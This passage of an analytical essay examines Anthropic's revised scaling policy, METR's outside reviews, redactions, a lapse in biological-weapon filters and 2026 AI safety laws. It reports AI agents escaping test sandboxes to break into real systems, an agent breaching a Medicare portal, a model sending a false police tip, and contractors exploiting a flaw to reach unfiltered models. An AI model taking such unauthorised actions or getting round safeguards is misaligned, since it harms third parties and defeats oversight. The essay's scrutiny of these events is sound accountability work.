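Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, or who had relied on those promises. He also admitted that he had doubted from the start that companies could stop states from stealing their models if powerful AI came soon. He had supported the goal anyway because he expected companies to object to whatever they couldn't do and to revise their policies as they learned. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that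 Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, so he is a better witness to how the policy worked in 2025 than to what employees said about it in 2023. Habryka was a party to the conversations he describes, but he favours slowing AI down and had an interest in showing that his prediction was right.

Another commenter objected to the reasoning behind the change. Karnofsky had described a company tempted to understate a danger because admitting it would have serious consequences for the business, and the company had responded by removing those consequences. The commenter thought the temptation would return as safety and commercial success came into greater conflict, and that Anthropic would now be free to release very dangerous models. Karnofsky replied that he had been describing psychological pressure, not orders from executives, and that people often feel pressure not to admit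 they were wrong. He also said that a stricter commitment was not necessarily less reckless than a flexible one.

In a companion post, Mowshowitz argued that a company can reasonably have both firm commitments and looser goals, but only if some of its commitments really are firm, and he thought none of Anthropic's were.

GovAI's researchers disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but later viewed it more favorably. They still believed that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought intense public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators. They expected a much milder reaction to a Risk Report that admitted the risk was too high and explained why the company was proceeding. But they had never thought a pause was likely. If Anthropic had kept the promise and used its escape clause, it would have been tempted to argue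 that its models added little to the danger from other developers' models.

They thought Anthropic could have offered more in return, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals or a requirement that the board approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. They also complained that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic later partly addressed this complaint by giving evaluators lasting access to its safety practices, as Nolan reported in September 2026 in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

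### Why each side can claim to be lowering the danger

A company that faces a compulsory pause can avoid it by building the required safeguards, by concluding that its model has not crossed the threshold, or by rewriting the rule. Critics of version 3.0 value the old rule because it gave Anthropic a reason to build the safeguards. Karnofsky thought this worked only when Anthropic could realistically build them, as it could for jailbreaks. When Anthropic had no prospect of building them in time, the threat of a pause mainly gave it a reason to conclude that its model was below the threshold or to rewrite the rule, and it rewrote the rule in February 2026.

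Suppose that a model really is dangerous. The old policy reduces the expected harm by

(chance that staff admit the danger) × (chance that the company then pauses) × (share of the harm that a pause prevents).

The new policy reduces it by

(chance that staff admit the danger) × (share of the harm prevented by whatever the company then chooses to do).

The figures below are invented, but they show how two reasonable people could reach opposite conclusions.

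| | A critic's guess | A supporter's guess |
|---|---|---|
| **Old policy:** staff admit the danger | 60% | 30% |
| The company then pauses | 50% | 20% |
| Harm that a pause prevents | 80% | 50% |
| *Total harm prevented* | *24%* | *3%* |
| **New policy:** staff admit the danger | 90% | 90% |
| Harm that the company's chosen response prevents | 10% | 30% |
| *Total harm prevented* | *9%* | *27%* |

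Both people in the table expect staff to be more candid when candour has milder consequences. They disagree about how much the threat of a pause suppresses bad news, whether the company would keep its promise, what it would do voluntarily, and whether one company stopping would help. Karnofsky doubted that it would, because some competitors would see the pause as an opportunity, and because a danger that nobody could yet demonstrate would not alarm the public. The sums leave out safeguards that a company builds early to avoid a pause. Counting them would favour the old policy wherever they are feasible.

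Events since February bear on some of these guesses. Karnofsky had written that he did not expect any leading AI company to slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. In September, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had temporarily halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after their AI agents escaped the limits of their tests and took unauthorised actions on the internet. In November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model. Amodei said he might extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

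Anthropic will sometimes delay its work without having promised to, which supports the new policy. But it did so after embarrassing incidents or during heavy criticism, and six weeks is far less than the years Karnofsky thought the old rule might require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the November delay, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a worrying model, and the new policy depends much more on their being willing.

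The evidence on candour is also mixed. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in August, when doing so carried no automatic penalty, as Karnofsky would have predicted. But it also revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July, making it harder to cross each time. In April it specified that AI would have to double the pace of progress itself, not just researchers' productivity. Both changes may have been sound, but they were also convenient for the company, so dropping the pause may not have removed all of the pressure.

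### Eight developers rank the rules

For *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) asked people who build AI products what they thought of the European Union's AI Act. They ran a 90-minute workshop in November 2025 at a startup that makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers. The eight participants were three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner.

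The researchers had reduced the relevant parts of the law to 14 requirements. Participants worked in small groups to compare these with what the company already did and to suggest ways of meeting them. The whole team then placed each suggestion on a chart by likely impact and effort, discussing each one until everybody agreed. They put technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management in the "Money Pit", the corner for low impact and high effort.

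Developers said the documentation had "negligible" value apart from compliance. They said they already looked for risks when they tested and reviewed code, and they saw the formal process as something for auditors. But they already wanted logs of what the AI system did, which the law also requires, because customers' descriptions of errors were often incomplete. A single tool could meet both the legal requirement and their own need.

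Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos concluded that developers take a rule seriously when they can see that it helps users or their own work, and are otherwise likely to treat it as box-ticking. Power makes a similar point about pilots, who accept checklists that fit the way they already fly. After the workshop, one participant saw governance less as a "necessary evil", although seven of the eight participants still agreed that it competed with product quality for time and resources.

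The study covers one meeting at one company, and requiring a group to agree can hide disagreements among its members. Jarvers was also the startup's governance officer, so participants were giving their opinions to a colleague responsible for the work they were criticising. A facilitator and a co-author, both from outside the company, reduced this problem. Jarvers's position may even make the low score for documentation more believable, since he had a professional interest in a higher one.

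The results may not apply to companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The startup had about ten people in development and related roles, used models that other companies had trained, and sold nothing in the law's high-risk categories. In a team that small, everyone may already know most of what a risk assessment would contain. Karnofsky found writing the safeguards report useful because the knowledge was spread across many departments.

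The developers also estimated "impact" themselves. They would know whether a document helps them fix a bug, but they had no special knowledge of whether it would help prevent a rare disaster. The study does show how easily capable people can come to see risk management as paperwork for somebody else. A larger developer could have the same problem if its engineers never use the risk assessments its specialists write.

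### Staff at other companies

People from OpenAI and Google DeepMind who have spoken publicly have tended to talk more about priorities and the freedom to speak than about how particular thresholds work. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as co-leader of an OpenAI team that studied how to control future AI, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Leike knew what resources his team had received, but he was leaving after a disagreement with OpenAI's leaders and soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. His complaint suggests that a company can have a safety framework and still give safety work too few resources, but he did not say whether the framework had changed any decision about a model.

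The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, and that whistleblower laws were inadequate because many of the risks were not yet illegal. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Until that May, OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Silence from former staff in those years is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied.

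Employees who speak up inside a company may also lack power. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos cite interviews by Ali and colleagues with people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. These employees had no formal authority, so they had to rely on diplomatic persuasion, and they took personal risks when they argued for safeguards.

Anthropic promises not to impose agreements that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Staff can report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports. When the company introduced Risk Reports in February 2026, it planned to show the unredacted text to all regular staff with clearance, and noted that they could object if the public version left out too much. In July it reduced the guaranteed number of staff with access to 200, explaining that it was growing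 and needed to restrict access to its most sensitive information. Restricting access is a reasonable precaution against leaks and theft, but it leaves fewer employees able to tell whether a redaction has hidden something important.

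## How safeguards and risk reports held up under outside scrutiny

Karnofsky's best example of the old policy at work was Anthropic's filters against biological weapons. Six months after he published his account, the company disclosed that tens of thousands of contractors had used its models without those filters for eleven months.

### The contractors without filters

AI developers pay people to talk to their models and rate the answers, and they use the ratings in training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to the August Risk Report, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*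 (2026), a blog post on what the report means for cybersecurity, also describes an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier.

The cause was a flag, a setting attached to requests, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the unfiltered exchanges never reached reviewers, and checking the logs would not have revealed the problem.

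The gap opened in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3 and told its board why it believed the safeguards met the standard. Evidence about a filter usually concerns its strength, such as how long an expert needs to get past it. Even when that evidence is sound, the approval can be mistaken, because safety also depends on whether every route to the model passes through the filter, which no test of the filter itself would reveal. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts and covers 99% of the traffic. An attacker who picks a route at random gets through about 2% of the time, but one who knows about the uncovered route gets through every time.

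Anthropic rated its biological risk again in its February 2026 Risk Report, while the gap was still open. It has since written that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The officials who signed off the Nimrod's safety case had the fatal hazard on their list and left it unresolved. Anthropic's list omitted the hazard, so even a careful reader of the report could have missed it. The prospect of having to explain an exemption later had restrained Karnofsky's colleagues, but it can't work when nobody responsible for the safeguards knows about the exemption.

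An attacker would have needed a job with one of the vendors, the outside firms that supplied and vetted the contractors. Many vendors had no screening that could stop even someone with basic training who wanted to make a known weapon. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that such a person could probably have been hired, for example as a red-teamer, who is paid to try to make a model misbehave. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with a model instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

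Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but 757 of them came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

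The search is reassuring about the 62, since staff read all of them. It provides weaker evidence about the red-teaming transcripts, where a malicious contractor would have looked most like an honest one. If 9% of those transcripts had concealed real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 1 in 20 chance of missing all of it. Reading the flagged transcripts also can't show how many harmful ones Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

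In April 2026, an outsider alerted Anthropic to a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use the models directly, and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable at the time, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

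### Why a defensive company would have written less

The filter gap looks like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic gained nothing from a gap it didn't know about, and a setting that applies more broadly than intended is a common software fault. Approvals in May 2025 and February 2026 both missed the gap, which is evidence that reviewers can examine the listed risks carefully before signing off and still do nothing about unlisted ones.

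The disclosure is hard to explain as self-protection. Anthropic raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low", in effect telling readers that its first Risk Report had been wrong. It also wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A lawyer for someone harmed by one of those issues could quote that sentence in court. In the accounting studies, companies that had given such warnings were punished more often.

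Anthropic's policy requires it to say where practice departed from the previous report. A sentence or two would have met that requirement, but Anthropic also gave the number of contractors and added a footnote about red-teamers. It says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

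The timing of the disclosure was less impressive. The gap closed in April, but the report describing it came out on 14 August. Waiting for the next Risk Report gave Anthropic time to search the transcripts, but other developers with the same fault had to wait longer to learn about it.

### What METR found in the reports

Anthropic discovered the filter gap itself. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, provides an outside view of the rest of the company's case, having reviewed its risk documents several times in 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR expected the public version to reflect the changes.

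In May METR reviewed the section of the February Risk Report on automated research, where Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse and badly framed, and its own earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

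METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented. Anthropic's leaders had therefore approved a correct conclusion on an argument too weak to establish it, and the same argument could have led them to approve a false conclusion about a more dangerous model. The miscounted answer appears to be an accident, although it favored Anthropic's conclusion.

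For the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR drew on material from its March work, including a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR again expected the company to amend the public text. Outside criticism was therefore able to change what Anthropic wrote, a smaller effect than changing a model or a release date.

The October review covered misalignment, the danger that a model might act against its developer's intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on the internal version of the August report. Their best guess, like Anthropic's rating, was that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe,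 and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

Anthropic and its reviewers both rated the risk "low", but for different reasons, which a reader could not tell from the rating alone. If the reviewers are right, the procedures were not what kept the public safe in the summer of 2026. A low rating that depends on models being weak stops being valid when stronger models arrive, whereas good safeguards can keep a rating valid for longer.

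### A threshold that changed three times

The November review returned to automated research, where Anthropic had been rewriting its threshold.

| Date | What a model had to do to cross the threshold | Judgement at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026, under the old policy | At the lower level, the work of an entry-level researcher; at the higher level, "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress | Anthropic: Opus 4.6 could not do the entry-level work |
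| April 2026 | Double the pace of progress itself, and not just researchers' productivity | |
| July 2026 | Double the usual pace; keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed does not count | Anthropic, in August: faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2"; METR, in November: plausibly crossed by the July models |

These revisions changed both how hard the threshold was to cross and who could check whether it had been crossed. Outsiders with access to a model can test it on a junior researcher's tasks, but to find out whether a company's progress has doubled, they need its unreleased models, training records and staff. Anthropic had a scientific reason to move away from task tests, because its clearest ones had saturated, meaning models already scored too well for the tests to measure improvement. As ai.rud.is noted, the company kept its rating for automated research at "low"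 in August, but with less conviction than before.

Anthropic also reworded its threshold for novel biological weapons. It had covered models that could "significantly help" people make them, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, the August report says the models may significantly help such people but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to declare it crossed. Mowshowitz thought the new research threshold acceptable, but worried that the biological one covers only one way AI might help. He expects developers to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it hasn't crossed one. He thought the big release decisions had been good so far, but wanted companies to keep to their thresholds even when doing so seems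 pointless, because advance commitments are meant to guard against later rationalisation.

METR based its November judgement on a much larger investigation. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

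Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index combining many test scores, which had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

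Even if all these central figures are right, they do not settle whether Anthropic crossed its threshold. At twice the old pace, the company makes one extra year of progress each year. If AI supplies 80% of that extra progress, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. Anthropic would then be below the threshold if it counts only AI's own contribution, but would have reached it if AI need only explain most of a doubling. METR's figures are also for October, while the review concerned the models of 15 July. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

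### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

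The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess. If Anthropic thought the figure was probably a little under two, and possibly lower, it could honestly write that the figure had not reached two. But the public version omitted the uncertainty, which mattered because two was the threshold. Readers of that version would have thought Anthropic was still some distance from the threshold, when according to the private version it might already have reached it.

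Commercial secrecy is a poor explanation for this omission. A rival might learn something useful from Anthropic's training metrics or forecasts, but almost nothing from being told that an estimate just under two might be too low. Careless drafting is possible in a 186-page report. Defensiveness is a somewhat better explanation, because crossing the threshold would have made headlines and made the models "highly capable" under the policy, the class for which Anthropic promises to delay in some circumstances. The wording is the clearest sign of secondary risk management in Anthropic's 2026 reports, but it is only one sentence, and Anthropic gave METR the document that exposed it.

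The company later became more specific. In September, according to Mowshowitz, the system card for Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. METR's estimate came six weeks later.

### Who decides what the public sees

METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private.

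Anthropic told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to develop AI faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

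This reason has some merit even for people who don't care about Anthropic's profits, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing how to achieve it would raise the primary risk. But a company can use the same argument to hide evidence on the question where the public most needs to check it. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

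Meanwhile, news outlets widely reported the headline number. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check that figure against the most important evidence. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all. He suggested that Congress ask to see the full version.

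Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued in September that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. When they do, developers can copy safety methods that work elsewhere, and scientists with no stake in the industry can join the debate. Readers can also judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. Her example was METR's investigation of an OpenAI security incident. METR had published its methods, though not its prompts or code, and Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. The November assessment was much less transparent, perhaps because the facts of a past incident are less useful to a competitor than details of how to train a model.

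Redactions might make a company look worse or better than it is, and in two cases from 2026 they seem to have made Anthropic look better. In the first, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples withheld from the public version of its August report. In the second case, Anthropic had asked an instance of its model Mythos 5 to review a draft of the misalignment section, with access to internal messages, documents and code. After 24 minutes, the model found the section candid and largely faithful. But it objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment, and argued that the company could have published an abstracted version.

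A model reviewing its own maker's report has an obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic could have withheld the review, but it published it and called the criticisms fair, although it said it had lacked the time to address some of them in more detail. According to the review, senior people had also argued both for and against raising the misalignment rating, which is some evidence that approval was not a formality, at least on that question.

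### How independent METR is

Anthropic had even more power over the October review than over the November one, because it could have vetoed publication. It didn't use the veto and made no redactions. METR changed some wording and improved part of its method after hearing Anthropic's comments, but it changed none of its conclusions. An unused veto can still make a reviewer cautious, though a phrase like "far from adequate" suggests the veto had little effect here.

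On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), reports that the team has six members, with company hardware and workspace, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

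According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for the November assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. That may be a stronger pressure than money, because METR can evaluate little without access. METR also has an intellectual stake, since it first proposed safety frameworks and presumably wants them to succeed.

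METR's record gives some grounds for trust. It criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May and October, and in November it contradicted the company's public position on the threshold. It also doesn't seem to have been looking for alarming results, since Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. A sceptic could reply that METR has agreed each time that the catastrophic risk was low, which is the conclusion that matters most to Anthropic's business. Both the criticism and the agreement are consistent with an honest reviewer and a company whose models were not yet very dangerous. Outside review would be properly tested only if a reviewer found the risk too high while a profitable release was waiting.

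Anthropic also controlled what METR could study and could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not reached a conclusion by then, so there is no reason to think Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But this split is one of the few measures of how much effort goes into lowering the primary risk, and outsiders still don't have it.

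The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out. Mowshowitz thought it should ask for one next time.

### Late detection and late reporting

A developer can be slow to disclose an incident because it hasn't noticed it, or because it has noticed and keeps quiet. Failing to notice is mainly a failure to control the danger. Fear of blame would be most likely to show when a developer knows about an incident and doesn't disclose it.

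| What happened | When | When the developer found it | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real system | January 2026 | August 2026 | By 9 September 2026 |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | June 2026 | Unclear | September 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July 2026 | Within about two months | About two months after the tip |

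Anthropic documented the January incident best. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which a model broke into somebody else's systems during a test of its hacking skills. Each time, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic announced three of these incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. To disclose quickly, it had let an AI agent conduct the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting material for METR, and found the fourth incident in the missing set.

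Most of the delay in disclosing that incident came before Anthropic knew about it. Finding the break-in took about seven months, and publishing took less than six weeks after that. Preparing for an outside review exposed the mistake before METR had reviewed anything, a benefit that would not appear in a count of METR's findings. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely, and the search found the four known incidents again but nothing else as severe. The breadth of the search suggests that Anthropic wanted to know about any other incidents.

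The three original incidents still count against Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic argued in its August report that it would probably notice if its models were behaving dangerously. Mowshowitz objected that the company had not noticed 141,006 test runs with unintended access to the internet until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

Anthropic was less candid about the causes. In a letter to Congress, it attributed the incidents to the misconfigured tests and not to "misaligned goals" in its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the company later backed away from this explanation, and that Amodei agreed it could have handled the matter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributes the incidents both to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness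 to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The letter looks defensive, because a misconfigured test is easier to forgive than a model that will break into a stranger's computer to finish an assignment, and because its readers were the people most able to punish the company. A follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar, who had demanded information in August, listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered. One was whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, when in fact there had been others.

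Much less is known about the Medicare breach. Information Age (2026), in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, reported that the Australian government did not hear of the June breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The two dates don't show whether OpenAI took three months to notice the breach or knew in June and said nothing. Late discovery would mean that OpenAI could not see what its own agents were doing, while silence would mean that it left a government unable to protect its own system. A good incident report would give the date when someone at OpenAI understood what had happened, which would settle much of the question.

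The false police tip involved both kinds of delay. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted it to a site about unsolved murders, where it was marked as spam. Fortune (2026) reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Nobody acted on the tip, so it did little harm, but the police needed to know it was false while they might still have followed it up. Commercial secrecy is a weak excuse for delay in either the police or the Medicare case, since a developer can warn the owner of an affected system privately without revealing how it trains its models. Some laws now set deadlines for such reports.

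### The company with the most evidence against it

Most of the failures described here are Anthropic's, and most of the documents that reveal them are Anthropic's too. The number of failures that outsiders know about is roughly

(failures that happened) × (share the company found) × (share it made public).

If a company has 20 failures, finds half of them and publishes 80% of those, outsiders will know of eight. If a second company has 60 failures, finds a quarter of them and publishes a fifth of those, outsiders will know of three. The first company will look more than twice as bad, although the second had three times as many failures. A company that improved its monitoring would also look worse for a time, because it would find more failures.

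If journalists, investors and legislators treat each disclosure as proof of unusual carelessness, employees and executives at other developers have a reason to disclose less. But openness doesn't make a failure harmless. Anthropic's admission that contractors worked without the filters makes its future reports more credible, but the safeguard was still missing for months.

Comparisons between companies are fairer when the same outsider examines several of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the danger from AI agents working inside their companies. Except where noted in the report, none of the four withheld anything important to its conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal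 agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified the fixes.

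## How legal duties change what the documents are for

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Before then, a company that ignored its framework risked little more than criticism. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has a code of practice with much the same effect. Governments can now use a framework that a company once wrote voluntarily as evidence against that company.

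### What the four sets of rules require

The American laws cover models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, and their main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has much of the same wording but a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly outside audit, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

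The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable models. Developers can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they meet these duties. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed it.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | July 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
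| Publish | A framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same as California | Summaries where the risk calls for them; the EU's AI Office gets the full versions |
| Follow | The company's own framework | The company's own framework | The company's own framework | Its own framework, and a rule to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable |
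| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Audit | None | None | Yearly, by an independent outsider | The company reviews its own compliance at least yearly |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

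All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger. In Europe, the AI Office can now demand documents, examine models and order a developer to reduce a risk (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Under the EU AI Act's *Article 101*, the Commission can also fine a developer for giving it incomplete or misleading information.

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at close to $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes, while 3% of its turnover would be $600 million. California legislators considered a maximum of $10 million before cutting it to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*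 reports that New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million.

Only the state attorneys general can seek these penalties. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. But the California and New York laws preserve people's existing rights. Someone harmed by an AI system could still sue the developer for negligence, and could present the framework as evidence of what the developer had thought necessary.

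### Why a company might promise less

Suppose a company's framework promises that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks will get past its filters. If 2% get through one month, the company has broken its framework and the attorney general can sue. If it instead promises only "robust safeguards, which we review regularly", a breach will be very hard to prove. The threat of a lawsuit makes the specific promise more believable, but it also means the company's lawyers will prefer the vague one.

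This vagueness predates the legal duties. Stelling and colleagues found no company with a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, and most of the frameworks they graded were written before any of these duties applied. But a company that was vague because it didn't know how to measure the risk now has a reason to stay vague after it learns how.

A larger fine wouldn't solve this, because it would discourage companies from making precise promises as well as from breaking them. Rules about what a framework must contain can help. California's are weak because a company need only describe how it "approaches" each subject, even if that approach is lax. New York requires a detailed account of how the company "handles" each one, and a new state office can require further reports. The European code is the strictest. It requires signatories to set measurable risk levels, including at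 least one that their model has not yet reached. They must also leave a safety margin that allows for errors in similar past assessments and for the chance that somebody switches off safeguards, as happened with Anthropic's contractors.

Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball's argument that SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules may be a strength. Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for legislators to choose the best standards.

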